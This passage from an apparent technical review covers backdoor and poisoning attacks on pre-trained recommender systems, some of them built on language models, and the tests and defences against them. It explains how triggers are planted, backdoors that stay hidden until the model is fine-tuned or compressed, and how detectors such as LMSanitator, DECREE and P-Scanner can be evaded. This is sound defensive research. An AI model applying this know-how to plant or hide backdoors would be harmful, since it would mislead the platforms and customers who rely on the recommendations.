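An average over all users understates the effect of an attack on one group. In the AliEC prompt attack, a target item appeared, on average, in the top-ten recommendations of 1.27 per cent of users in their twenties and 0.12 per cent of other users. If a fifth of the platform's users were in their twenties, the overall figure would be 0.35 per cent.

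The signal is fairly strong within the group, which is a fifth of the platform's users, or about 1,200 people. A typical target item reaches 15 of them, whereas the clean pre-trained model would show it to an average of 0.2. Wu and colleagues didn't run their detector on separate groups, and doing so might find many of the targets it missed.

The tester has to guess the right groups, though. Gender, age, region and level of activity are obvious choices, but an attacker could combine them and target, say, women over 60 in one city. Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. With 20 groups and 109,000 items, the tester makes about 2.2 million comparisons, so a threshold that unmanipulated items cross once in 10,000 comparisons would still produce about 220 false alarms. Searching for suspicious items among half of the users and confirming them among the other half removes many accidental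 findings, but not items that the group really likes.

### Checking how concentrated the recommendations are

Another option is to test whether the recommendations for each user group are unusually concentrated on a set of items. This might reveal a backdoor even if no single target stands out. On CIKM, with the platform's own prompts, the 300 targets together filled nearly half the places in men's lists. No published study seems to have tested this as a way to find backdoors, so the suggestion is an inference.

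The Gini index is the usual measure of concentration. For n items sorted from least to most exposed, the definition in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) is equivalent to

$$G=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}k\,p_k-\frac{n+1}{n}$$

where p_k is the share of all exposure that goes to the item in position k. The index is 0 if all items get equal exposure and approaches 1 if one item gets everything. Four items with exposures of 1, 1, 2 and 6 have a Gini index of 0.4.

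In a large catalogue, an attack might barely change the Gini index. Suppose a clean model spreads its recommendations evenly over a tenth of CIKM's 130,000 items and never shows the rest. Its Gini index is 0.90. If an attack then gives 48 per cent of the places to 300 items that were never shown, the index rises only to 0.94. Coverage, the share of items that appear in any list, would improve slightly because of the 300 added items. But the share of places held by the 300 most recommended items would jump from 2 to 48 per cent. The jump would be smaller in practice because real recommenders favour bestsellers.

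The platform's own sales could help separate bestsellers from planted items. On CIKM, 300 random items would together receive about 460 of the platform's 200,000 clicks, or 0.2 per cent. If a group's most recommended items fill half of its lists but account for almost none of its clicks, the platform should find out why.

Concentrated recommendations can have innocent causes, such as new products or a trend that the provider's data captured earlier. Training can also narrow recommendations without an attacker. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) studies this in language-model recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, and uses the term "exposure collapse" for a fall of at least 30 per cent in the number of different items ranked first. Measuring concentration would also miss an attack that promotes a single product. A product that appeared in the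 top ten for 1.6 per cent of a group's users would fill fewer than one in 600 of the group's top-ten places.

### Trying likely triggers

Some backdoors stay inactive until a particular item or phrase appears, so counting ordinary recommendations won't reveal them. For a model that reads item IDs, the tester can add each item to the end of a sample of real histories and check whether another item jumps in the rankings. With 130,000 items and 100 histories, this takes 13 million recommendation lists, which is feasible for a small model such as SASRec. Testing every ordered pair of items would take 130,000 times as many.

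Such testing therefore cannot cover longer triggers, though models can learn them easily. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Recommender Systems*, planted secret five-item sequences so that owners could recognise stolen copies of their models. They built each sequence by repeatedly using a clean model to predict the next item and choosing one of the 100 least likely. After training on many copies of the sequence, the model ranked the correct next item first every time on all four datasets. On Steam games, its ordinary Recall@10 fell only from 19.93 to 19.90 per cent.

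Adding single items to real histories would probably not reveal this sequence, and a catalogue of 13,046 games allows about 3 × 10¹⁶ four-item histories, too many to test. Giving the model each game as a complete history would reveal it, because the model had also learned to predict the second item from the first alone. This takes only 13,046 queries, which is a good reason to include single-item histories in a test. An attacker could evade this test by training the model only on the last step.

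For a model that reads text, the tester can add characters, words or sentences to item titles, at the end or at random positions. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* found that BadRec worked with all three. It also describes using a language model to generate varied triggers for training a scanner, and a tester could generate test phrases the same way. Each phrase needs a harmless one of similar length as a control, because any change to a title can slightly change the item's rank. User profiles are easier to vary, because a prompt generator usually has only a few inputs, such as age and gender.

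Testing can't prove that a model has no backdoor, however many triggers the tester tries. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. For some kinds of model, this is true even if the tester has the weights and the training data. The result is about classifiers, but there is no obvious reason why recommenders should be safer. It matters less when an attacker wants to promote an item to many ordinary customers, because the item then has to appear in their recommendation lists, where the platform can count it.

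A provider could also offer evidence about how it trained the model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes how a provider can use cryptographic proofs to answer an auditor's questions about a model, including a recommender, without revealing the model or its training data. Some audits require training the model twice. The auditor still has to ask the right question, such as how often each item is the correct answer in the training data.

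### Scanning a shared text or image encoder

Most backdoor detectors are designed for classifiers with a fixed set of labels, which recommenders don't have. Two detectors examine the encoder directly, so they could suit recommenders that use a frozen text or image encoder. Neither is suited to the backdoors that Wu and colleagues planted, which involve item IDs and user groups.

*LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) looks for backdoors that make a text encoder produce the same output vector whenever a trigger phrase appears. In a recommender like UniSRec, such a vector could place any product with the phrase in its description near the bestsellers. The detector inserts word vectors into clean sentences and adjusts these vectors until the encoder produces an abnormal output, so it doesn't have to guess the phrase. In tests on 960 language models, half of them clean, it classified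 92.8 per cent correctly. A platform would need only some clean sentences to run it, but nobody seems to have tried the method on a recommender.

DECREE similarly searches for the smallest patch that makes an image encoder produce similar outputs for unrelated pictures. In an example from *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), a trigger patch raised the average similarity between pictures from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one. DECREE assumes that the same patch works on all pictures, and a more careful attacker can avoid using such a patch. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that DECREE missed in all ten models they checked, five before fine-tuning and five after. Another detector, CLIP-Inspector, flagged all five of their backdoored CLIP models. It works only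 on CLIP, which some recommenders use, and would need to be adapted from classification to ranking.

### Testing again after adaptation

*Poison-then-Hide* also shows why testing a model once isn't enough. The attacker simulates the customer's fine-tuning on similar data, plants a backdoor that should survive it, and then trains the model not to respond to the trigger until after release. In a test with satellite photographs, the trigger worked on 0.01 per cent of them before the customer's fine-tuning and on 87 per cent afterwards.

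The first figure is less impressive than it looks because, before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on these photographs was about 2 per cent, no better than guessing among 45 classes. But a tester would have had the same difficulty, since the model had little useful behaviour to examine at that stage. The attack also depends on the attacker predicting the customer's task. When Jin and colleagues planted it using photographs of house numbers and the customer fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the success rate was only 0.04 per cent.

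Language models can have similar backdoors. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that activate when a user fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way. In one case, the model then inserts advertisements. The survey also describes models that behave normally until the user compresses them to run on cheaper hardware. Wu and colleagues' prompt attack trains the model to react to prompts, so a test without them may show little.

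The final test should use the exact version that will serve customers, with the same prompts, fine-tuning and compression. Adapting a trusted model in the same way shows which changes the adaptation itself causes. A pass applies only to the version tested, so the platform has to repeat the test when it retrains the model or adopts new weights.

Adaptation can also remove a backdoor, but a tester shouldn't rely on a single run. The secret five-item sequences survived fine-tuning on a small amount of new data. In tests on film ratings, with an unpopular film as the first item, Recall@10 for the sequence was 100, 74, 100 and 23 per cent when the new data amounted to 1, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the original histories, respectively. The uneven results suggest that chance played a large part.

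### What a test report should include

A reader needs five measures to judge the result:

| Measure | What to state |
|---|---|
| Absolute exposure | The number and share of users who see the item in their top ten, and how many places in each list the suspicious items fill together |
| Relative change | The increase over a reference model, and which reference model it is |
| Target and other users | The exposure in each group as well as the ratio between them |
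| Ordinary accuracy | How often the true next item is in the top ten, for each group |
| False alarms | How many items the same procedure flags in a model that the tester trusts |

Relative change is the easiest of these to misread. The next table shows the average HIT@10 of Wu and colleagues' 300 target items in the attack on all users, reading the published figures as percentages:

| Comparison | Ratio | Rise in percentage points |
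|---|---|---|
| CIKM, clean pre-trained model against local model | 10 | 0.004 |
| CIKM, attacked model against local model | 3,300 | 1.32 |
| CIKM, attacked model against clean pre-trained model | 330 | 1.32 |
| AliEC, clean pre-trained model against local model | 4 | 0.012 |
| AliEC, attacked model against local model | 410 | 1.65 |
| AliEC, attacked model against clean pre-trained model | 100 | 1.64 |

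The clean CIKM model showed the targets ten times as often as the local model did, so a rule that flagged every tenfold increase would wrongly flag an honest provider. The choice of reference model can also make the attack on CIKM look ten times stronger or weaker. The attack on AliEC gave the targets more exposure than the one on CIKM, yet its ratios to the reference models are much lower. Small user counts make the ratios harder to interpret, since a HIT@10 of 0.016 per cent among AliEC's 6,000 platform users is one person.

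Ratios between groups have the same weakness. After fine-tuning, the replacement attacks on groups had similar ratios between target users and other users, 2.1 on CIKM and 2.5 on AliEC. But the targets' HIT@10 within the group was six times as high on AliEC (0.66 per cent) as on CIKM (0.11 per cent).

A backdoored model can be about as accurate as a clean one, so good accuracy doesn't show that a model is safe. In the BadRec experiments with LLaRA on LastFM, a music dataset, the clean model's first choice was correct in 48 per cent of cases, and the backdoored models' first choices were correct in 47 to 52 per cent. Accuracy is still worth reporting by group, because a strong attack on one group can sharply reduce accuracy for that group.

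To make detection rates comparable, a tester can set the threshold on a trusted model so that it flags a fixed share of innocent items, then report how many planted ones it finds. Zhang and colleagues, who designed AlignPoison, did this with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent when they ran a detector on their attack's fake accounts. For items, the rate has to be much lower, since 1 per cent of CIKM's catalogue is 1,300 products. To find out how many planted items the procedure misses, the tester needs a model with a known backdoor, which they can create by altering a copy of the trusted model.

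## Defences a model provider can apply

An honest provider can filter its data before training, train the model to resist manipulation, sign and document what it releases, and withdraw a version that turns out to be bad. These steps don't restrain a dishonest provider, who would skip or fake them. There is also less evidence for these defences than for the attacks. In the experiments on these defences, the same party trains and uses the model, so the results don't show how much protection remains after a platform adapts the released weights.

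### Giving suspicious users less weight

A provider that deletes every account it suspects will lose honest customers with unusual tastes, while one that deletes only obvious fakes will miss careful attackers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *LoRec*, keep all the histories but let suspicious ones count for less in training. Their method addresses fake users and works alongside an existing sequential recommender:

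1. A small added network, the calibrator, reads the item vectors in a user's history together with the recommender's predictions. It outputs p, the estimated probability that the user is fake.
2. The calibrator trains on artificial fake histories, labelled 1, and on the provider's own users, labelled 0. Some of the provider's users may be fakes that nobody has noticed, so an extra term is meant to discourage extreme estimates. (The printed formula would encourage them, probably because a minus sign is missing.)
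3. A language model from the Llama 2 family receives the history as a list of item descriptions, with the request to assess how likely the user is to be a fraudster. LoRec turns the output into a vector and trains the calibrator's summary of the user to point in the same direction.
4. At intervals, LoRec compares each user's p with the average. Users above the average lose one point from a running coefficient ξ, and the remaining users share the lost points equally.

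The user's part of the training loss is then multiplied by

$$w_u=\frac{\sigma(\xi_u)}{\sigma(\xi_0)}$$

where ξ₀ is the starting value of the coefficient, so everyone begins with a weight of 1. The language model is there because the calibrator has seen only one kind of fake history, and general knowledge about shopping may help it recognise others.

Some users are always above the average, even in clean data, so the method will flag some honest users. If a dataset has 10,000 honest users and 100 fake ones, and 30 per cent of the honest users and 80 per cent of the fakes exceed the average, then 3,000 of the 3,080 users above it are honest. Deleting them all would remove far more honest users than fakes, so the gradual correction works better. Each update lowers the average fake user's coefficient by 0.71 and raises the average honest user's by 0.007. After ten updates, the average fake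 user's coefficient would fall from a starting value of 2 to about −5, leaving less than 1 per cent of the original weight.

The paper's proof covers only these averages. An honest customer with persistently odd taste could land above the line in almost every update and lose influence as a fake account does. That customer would still get recommendations, but the model would learn less from people like them. LoRec's main results don't include the number of honest users whose weight was reduced.

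The tests used fake accounts equal to 1 per cent of users, promoting five items that nobody had in their top 50 before the attack. The victim was a SASRec that represents items by their text. The artificial fakes came from the bandwagon attack, which surrounds the target with popular items, so the calibrator had no examples of the other attacks. DP and Rev construct their fake histories by optimisation. The figures are the targets' HIT@50 in per cent:

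| Dataset and attack | No defence | Language model's vector alone | LoRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games, random items | 0.889 | 0.303 | 0.068 |
| Games, bandwagon | 0.904 | 0.235 | 0.105 |
| Games, DP | 0.458 | 0.319 | 0.103 |
| Games, Rev | 0.858 | 0.432 | 0.080 |
| Arts, random items | 5.646 | 1.338 | 0.576 |
| Arts, bandwagon | 4.078 | 0.679 | 0.436 |
| Arts, DP | 1.978 | 0.790 | 0.440 |
| MIND news, random items | 0.215 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
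| MIND news, bandwagon | 0.259 | 0.219 | 0.012 |
| MIND news, DP | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.004 |

LoRec removed between 77 and 98 per cent of the targets' exposure. In the random attack on Arts, each target reached about 400 users instead of 4,000. LoRec did not measurably reduce accuracy. On clean MIND data, HIT@10 was 11.33 per cent with LoRec and 11.29 per cent without it.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Every user needs a pass through the language model, which means 153,000 passes for MIND and 1.36 million for the data behind UniSRec. The prompt contains only the user's history, so a provider could store the results and reuse them until the history changes. A provider that pre-trains with a contrastive loss would also have to decide how to apply the weights, because such a loss compares users with one another.

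The attackers in these tests knew nothing about the model. An attacker who knew about LoRec could run candidate histories through a similar language model and keep only those that look genuine, or copy a real customer's history and add only the target item. AlignPoison's short, plausible histories would be a hard test for LoRec, but nobody seems to have tried it. Zhang and colleagues, who designed AlignPoison, found that an older detector did no better than chance on these histories.

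### Detecting descriptions written for the recommender

Fake-user filters don't help against a seller who rewrites a product's description, because the accounts and purchases are real. For this case, Wang and colleagues designed RewriteDetection, which looks for text that a language model probably wrote and that also changes how often the item gets recommended.

The detector cuts a description in two and gives the first half to a language model, which writes several continuations. If a language model also wrote the original, the continuations should share many phrases with the real second half. The first score, S_A, is the average overlap, measured in short word sequences. For the second, S_R, the detector replaces the real second half with each continuation and counts how often the recommender shows the item:

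$$S=S_A+\beta S_R,\qquad S_R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|\text{rec}(y)-\text{rec}(\hat{y}_k)|}{\text{all recommendations}}$$

Here y is the real second half, ŷ_k is the k-th of K continuations, and rec is the number of lists that contain the item. The detector flags the item if S exceeds 0.1.

Suppose the second half has 30 words and the detector counts only its 28 three-word sequences. Four shared sequences give an S_A of 0.14, which is enough to trigger a flag. Stock phrases such as "suitable for all skin types" could produce that much overlap in an honest description.

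The second score, S_R, is meant to separate harmless machine-written text from manipulation, but the way it is calculated keeps it very small. In the beauty dataset, 13,952 users with 50 recommendations each get 697,600 recommendations in total. An item that went from appearing in no lists to appearing in every list would have an S_R of 13,952/697,600, or 0.02, which is a fifth of the threshold. For TextSimu's result on UniSRec, where the target reached 5 per cent of users, S_R would be about 0.001. The second score therefore matters only if β is very large; otherwise, RewriteDetection is essentially a detector of machine-written text. The paper doesn't give the value of β.

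Wang and colleagues tested it on a mixture of original descriptions and TextSimu's rewrites:

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Honest items flagged, if half the test items were rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 94.8% | 92.5% | 5.1% |
| Instruments | 93.4% | 95.3% | 6.8% |
| Office | 94.8% | 96.2% | 5.2% |

The last column is an estimate because the paper doesn't state the proportion of rewrites, though its comparison with random guessing at 50 per cent suggests an even split. On a real platform, honest items would far outnumber manipulated ones. If 1 per cent of the 9,247 beauty products (about 92) had rewritten descriptions, the detector would find about 85 of them and also flag about 460 honest products. Only one flag in six or seven would be correct, so a flag could prompt a manual review but would not justify removing an item automatically.

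Honest sellers probably face a higher risk now than in the experiment. The Amazon descriptions date from before sellers could use chatbots, so nearly all the machine-written text in the experiment was malicious.

A seller who knows the method could rewrite the second half by hand, or put the popular keywords in the first half. The continuations would then probably repeat the keywords' theme, and replacing the second half would change the recommendations less. A provider can run the detector on its own training catalogue. But sellers on a platform that adopts the model can edit their texts long after the release, so the platform would have to run the same check on new and changed descriptions.

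### Scanning titles for hidden triggers

BadRec hides a trigger in item titles that usually doesn't fit the rest of the title, as in a camera whose name ends in "5v". P-Scanner, the defence in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, trains a language model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a title contains such an insertion.

The scanner is trained on ordinary titles, some left unchanged and others with one or several random tokens inserted. A second language model produces more fluent insertions, which make up a growing share of the examples as training proceeds. This second model then learns to produce more of the triggers that the scanner missed, and the scanner trains on those. In use, the scanner checks the recommender's candidate items and removes the suspicious ones.

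The April 2025 preprint reports these results for LLaRA with short character triggers at the end of titles. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the recommender chose the item with the trigger, and accuracy is the share of first choices that were correct when no item had a trigger:

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, P-Scanner | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, P-Scanner |
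|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, music | 99.2% | 0% | 50.4% | 41.0% |
| ML1M, films | 95.7% | 0% | 47.4% | 42.1% |
| Steam, games | 99.5% | 0% | 43.9% | 41.8% |

P-Scanner removes the attack, but the paper overstates how well it maintains recommendation quality. On LastFM, it lost almost a fifth of the correct answers. The most likely reason is that the scanner removed the right item from the list, which would mean that it wrongly flagged about one in five legitimate items on LastFM, one in nine on ML1M and one in twenty on Steam. These estimates are rough because the tests were small. The published fractions for LastFM are consistent with a test set of 122 histories, in which correct answers fell from 61 to 50.

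Simpler defences did worse than P-Scanner. Paraphrasing every title with a language model cut the attack success rate to between 2 and 10 per cent, but accuracy fell to about 30 per cent. Another method changes the user's history and checks whether the same item still ranks first, as an item with a trigger should. It left success rates between 46 and 85 per cent. An untuned language model used as the scanner raised so many false alarms on ML1M that accuracy dropped to about 10 per cent. Training two models against each other may matter less than the paper suggests, because when triggers appeared at random positions, a scanner trained only on random tokens scored slightly better than the full P-Scanner on ML1M and Steam.

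P-Scanner scans each title once, in advance, so it hardly slows down recommendations. In the tests, it was used after training, so the backdoor stayed in the model. A provider could scan titles before training to keep the backdoor from forming, but the paper's main experiments don't cover this. Scanning both before and after training would make sense, because in one of the paper's scenarios an employee plants a backdoor and sells the trigger to retailers, and that employee might add poisoned data after the first scan.

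An informed attacker would choose a trigger that fits in with ordinary product text, such as "gift edition" or "2-pack". Such phrases also appear in the text of legitimate products, which weakens the backdoor, but a rare and plausible phrase could fit in while avoiding this problem. P-Scanner also can't detect a trigger that isn't text, such as the popular purchase in AlignPoison.

### Training against small changes

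Filters need some idea of what an attack looks like. Adversarial training instead exposes the model to harmful changes while it learns, so that small changes have less effect later. The provider solves a minimum–maximum problem:

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{(u,i,j)}-\ln\sigma\bigl(\hat{x}_{ui}(\Delta)-\hat{x}_{uj}(\Delta)\bigr)$$

The inner step looks for the change Δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the ordinary BPR loss. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters Θ to reduce the loss under that change. Suppose the item a user chose scores 0.80 and a competing item scores 0.60. If all vectors have length one and ε is 0.1, the worst change lowers the first score to 0.70 and raises the second to 0.70. The loss grows from 0.60 to 0.69, and training widens the gap between the two items' scores.

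Adversarial personalised ranking (APR), an early form of adversarial training, trains a model to withstand changes to its parameters. It is one of the few forms with results on SASRec under several fake-user attacks, because the LoRec experiments included it as a comparison. On Games, APR cut the targets' HIT@50 by more than half for the random and Rev attacks but by only 2 per cent for DP. On Arts, it removed no more than 8 per cent of any attack's effect. It also reduced HIT@10 on clean MIND data from 11.3 to 10.3 per cent. Zhang, Sun and colleagues attribute the weak protection to APR preparing the model for changes that damage recommendations in general, whereas a promotion attack may leave general accuracy almost intact.

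A provider defending against sellers who edit images and text also can't know during training which product a seller will later promote. *Band Together*, by Xian and colleagues, therefore proposes UAT-MC, a defence that treats every item as a possible target. For each training example, UAT-MC alters the image and text vectors of both the chosen item and the competing one.

It also coordinates the two kinds of change, which otherwise tend to suit different users. For this, UAT-MC adds a term to the inner step that rewards agreement between the image gradient Γ_v and the text gradient Γ_t, the directions in which small changes to the vectors raise the loss fastest:

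$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\cos(\Gamma_{v}^{+},\Gamma_{t}^{+})+\cos(\Gamma_{v}^{-},\Gamma_{t}^{-})$$

The plus sign marks the chosen item and the minus sign marks the competitor. The outer step then minimises the ordinary loss and the loss under attack together, so the model keeps learning from unaltered items.

Xian and colleagues tested two recommenders that are not sequential, VBPR and MMGCN. They took 100 products with five interactions each and shifted the products' image and text vectors by up to 10 per cent of their length. The table shows HIT@50 in per cent under the strongest attack:

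| Dataset and model | No defence | Uncoordinated training | UAT-MC | Recall@10 lost with UAT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, VBPR | 4.14 | 2.45 | 1.54 | 5% |
| Baby, MMGCN | 3.42 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 17% |
| Sports, VBPR | 7.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 13% |
| Sports, MMGCN | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 18% |
| Clothing, VBPR | 1.44 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 13% |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 9.13 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 8% |

Adversarial training clearly works here, but it considerably reduces accuracy. Most of the benefit comes without coordinating the changes, and coordination made a large difference to the defence only for VBPR on baby products and clothing. Coordination also barely strengthened the attack, raising HIT@50 for VBPR on baby products from 4.11 to 4.14 per cent. This fits poorly with the idea that testing with uncoordinated changes seriously underestimates the danger.

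In computing, UAT-MC costs about twice as much per batch as ordinary training, because it takes one attacking step for every defending step.

The protection depends heavily on training with a large enough ε. In one test, a single-step attack of 10 per cent raised the exposure of clothing on VBPR by 3,558 per cent without a defence. The increase was still 522 per cent after training with changes of 5 per cent, and fell to 27 per cent after training with changes of 10 per cent. None of the attacks tested exceeded 10 per cent, so an attacker who knows the limit would make a bigger edit.

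### How robust training copes with realistic edits

Sellers do make bigger edits. *Beyond Covers and Titles* tested UAT-MC on a SASRec-style recommender with frozen SigLIP vectors, using the visible captions, stickers and hashtags of the REAP attack. Gains are again in percentage points of the catalogue. The study repeated the test with fonts and keywords that the defences had not met, and with an honest creator who repeats the video's own title on the cover:

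| Training | Gain from REAP | Gain with new fonts and keywords | Effect of the honest edit | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.2 | 17.9 | −10.3 | 0.0475 |
| Changes to image vectors only (AMR) | 2.4 | 18.9 | −0.9 | 0.0304 |
| UAT-MC | 16.5 | 19.5 | −0.6 | 0.0413 |
| Training on realistic edits | 16.4 | 10.0 | −6.7 | 0.0409 |

UAT-MC nearly halved the original attack's gain but gave no protection against the new fonts and keywords. Larger values of ε ruined the recommendations, so it could not be raised. AMR almost eliminated the original attack but reduced accuracy by more than a third, and it also failed to stop the new fonts and keywords.

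Training on realistic edits held up better. The training used 8,000 pairs of a video and an unrelated audience, with 12 edits prepared for each pair, and the model repeatedly trained on the most successful one. When the training penalised only rises in score, the model learned to mark down anything that looked edited, and an honest creator's video fell by almost 40 points. Penalising changes in both directions reduced the drop to 6.7 points.

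The defence's effect on accuracy also depends on the recommender. In a hybrid that used item IDs for videos with existing viewers, training on realistic edits reduced the attack's gain from 20.5 to 4.8 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Bounds that hold for every attack

A defence that has stopped known attacks may fail against new ones. A certified bound is a mathematical limit on the damage that any attack of a given kind can do, including new ones.

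*Beyond Covers and Titles* derives one for its own defence, Evidence-First Ranking (EFR). EFR scores a new video mainly from its footage, after masking any text in the frames, and lets the cover and title add only a small correction:

$$s=h\cdot\hat{z}+\gamma\,g\,(h\cdot r),\qquad \lVert h\rVert=1,\ \lVert r\rVert\le1,\ 0\le g\le1$$

Here h is the user's vector, ẑ comes from the footage, r comes from the cover and title, and g measures how well the cover and title match the footage. Two vectors of length one or less have a dot product between −1 and 1, so the correction always lies between −γ and γ. If the footage gives a score of 0.40 and γ is 0.02, the final score stays between 0.38 and 0.42. No cover or title could then lift the video into a user's top 500 if that requires a score of 0.45.

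Across the whole test, a γ of 0.02 guaranteed an average gain of at most 7.5 points, and the REAP attack achieved 5.4. At a γ of 0.1, the guaranteed limit rose to 27.7 points and REAP achieved 17.4. With the smaller γ, NDCG@10 fell by about 4 per cent for the combined list of new and established videos. Recommendations of new videos improved, with Recall@100 rising from 0.113 to 0.170, because footage predicted their audience better than covers and titles did. This advantage disappeared on a second dataset.

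An attacker who knows about EFR has to change the footage. Replacing 5 per cent of a video with clips from a popular one gained the attacker 3.4 points, and replacing half gained 23.9. An online shop would find the same idea harder to use, because the seller supplies both the photographs and the description, and neither corresponds to the footage.

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that can turn any existing recommender into one with a guarantee against poisoning by fake users. If the resulting recommender recommends N items to a user without an attack, it still recommends at least r of them under attack, where r depends on the number of fake users. The guarantee holds whatever the fake histories contain, so an attacker can get around it only by registering more accounts.

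PORE defends against attacks that degrade recommendations in general, and its guarantee is less useful against attacks that promote particular items. Suppose that, for a certain number of fake accounts, at least r = 8 of a user's N = 10 recommended items are guaranteed to stay on the list. An attacker promoting hundreds of items can then replace at most two of the ten, but a seller promoting one product needs only one place. The guarantee rules out that attack only if r equals N.

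### Which results apply to a released model

The tests of these defences differ in how closely they match the case of a provider that pre-trains a sequential recommender for others to adapt:

| Defence | Closest test | Main open question |
|---|---|---|
| LoRec | SASRec trained directly on poisoned histories | Does it work with contrastive pre-training? |
| RewriteDetection | Amazon descriptions, some rewritten by TextSimu | How many honest machine-written texts does it flag? |
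| P-Scanner | LLaRA and TALLRec, choosing from or judging given items | Does scanning before training prevent the backdoor? |
| UAT-MC | SASRec-style recommender with frozen encoders | Does the resistance survive fine-tuning? |
| EFR | SASRec-style recommender with frozen encoders | What could replace footage in a shop? |
| PORE | Recommenders that learn from ratings | Are the bounds tight enough for sequential models? |

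Once a provider's filtering has kept poisoned histories out of the weights, nothing the platform does later can bring them back. Resistance from adversarial training is less secure because it exists only in the weights, and a platform that fine-tunes all of them on ordinary data may gradually undo it. Freezing the trained layers would avoid this. The bound in EFR survives retraining as long as the platform keeps the same formula and γ.

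### Signing and documenting the release

An attacker who can't influence training may still replace the finished model, for example by breaking into a download server or publishing an altered copy under the provider's name. A digital signature lets the platform detect the replacement. The provider computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and signs it with a private key. The platform computes the hash of the file it received and uses the provider's public key to check that the signature matches it.

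A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly this file, but not that the training was clean. A dishonest provider can sign a model with a backdoor, and an honest provider can unknowingly sign a model that has learned from thousands of fake accounts. The platform therefore still needs to test a signed model.

The signature should cover everything that affects recommendations, including the text or image encoder, the list that links items to row numbers, the codebooks and any prompt generator. An attacker who swapped two rows in an unsigned item list could give an obscure product the vector of a bestseller without changing the weights. Signing adds almost no overhead and doesn't affect accuracy. An attacker who knows the model is signed would try to steal the private key or alter the model before the provider signs it. The provider can make both harder by keeping the key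 off the training machines and recording a hash of the weights as soon as training ends.

A data record provides some of the information about a model's training data that a signature doesn't. It should list the services that supplied the interaction histories, the period they cover, the filters the provider applied and the number of accounts removed. Hashes of the datasets let the provider show later that it hasn't changed them. The record is most useful to an honest provider that has to trace a problem.

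### Withdrawing a bad version

Suppose a provider discovers in June that 5,000 fake accounts joined one of its source services in March. If its records show that version 3 used data up to February and versions 4 and 5 used later data, the provider knows that version 3 is free of these accounts. Without the records, it would have to treat all three versions as suspect. The records help only if every release has its own number and hash and the provider never replaces a file under an old number.

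Platforms that have downloaded a compromised model still have their copies after the provider removes it from the download page, and the attack can persist in models they have fine-tuned from it. A recall notice therefore has to reach these platforms and name the affected versions, the promoted items if the provider knows them, and the user groups or triggers involved. Platforms also need to record which version each of their models came from, including small models distilled from the original.

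A platform that switches to the clean version of a model has to repeat its fine-tuning or prompt-tuning on that version, because continuing from the old model would retain part of the manipulation. The provider can keep this work manageable by leaving the item numbering and codebooks unchanged, unless they are part of the problem.

Going back to an earlier version is faster than waiting for a new one, but the platform loses the newer items and trends. The attacker may also still have accounts on the source service. If the provider retrains without removing them, the next version will contain the same attack.
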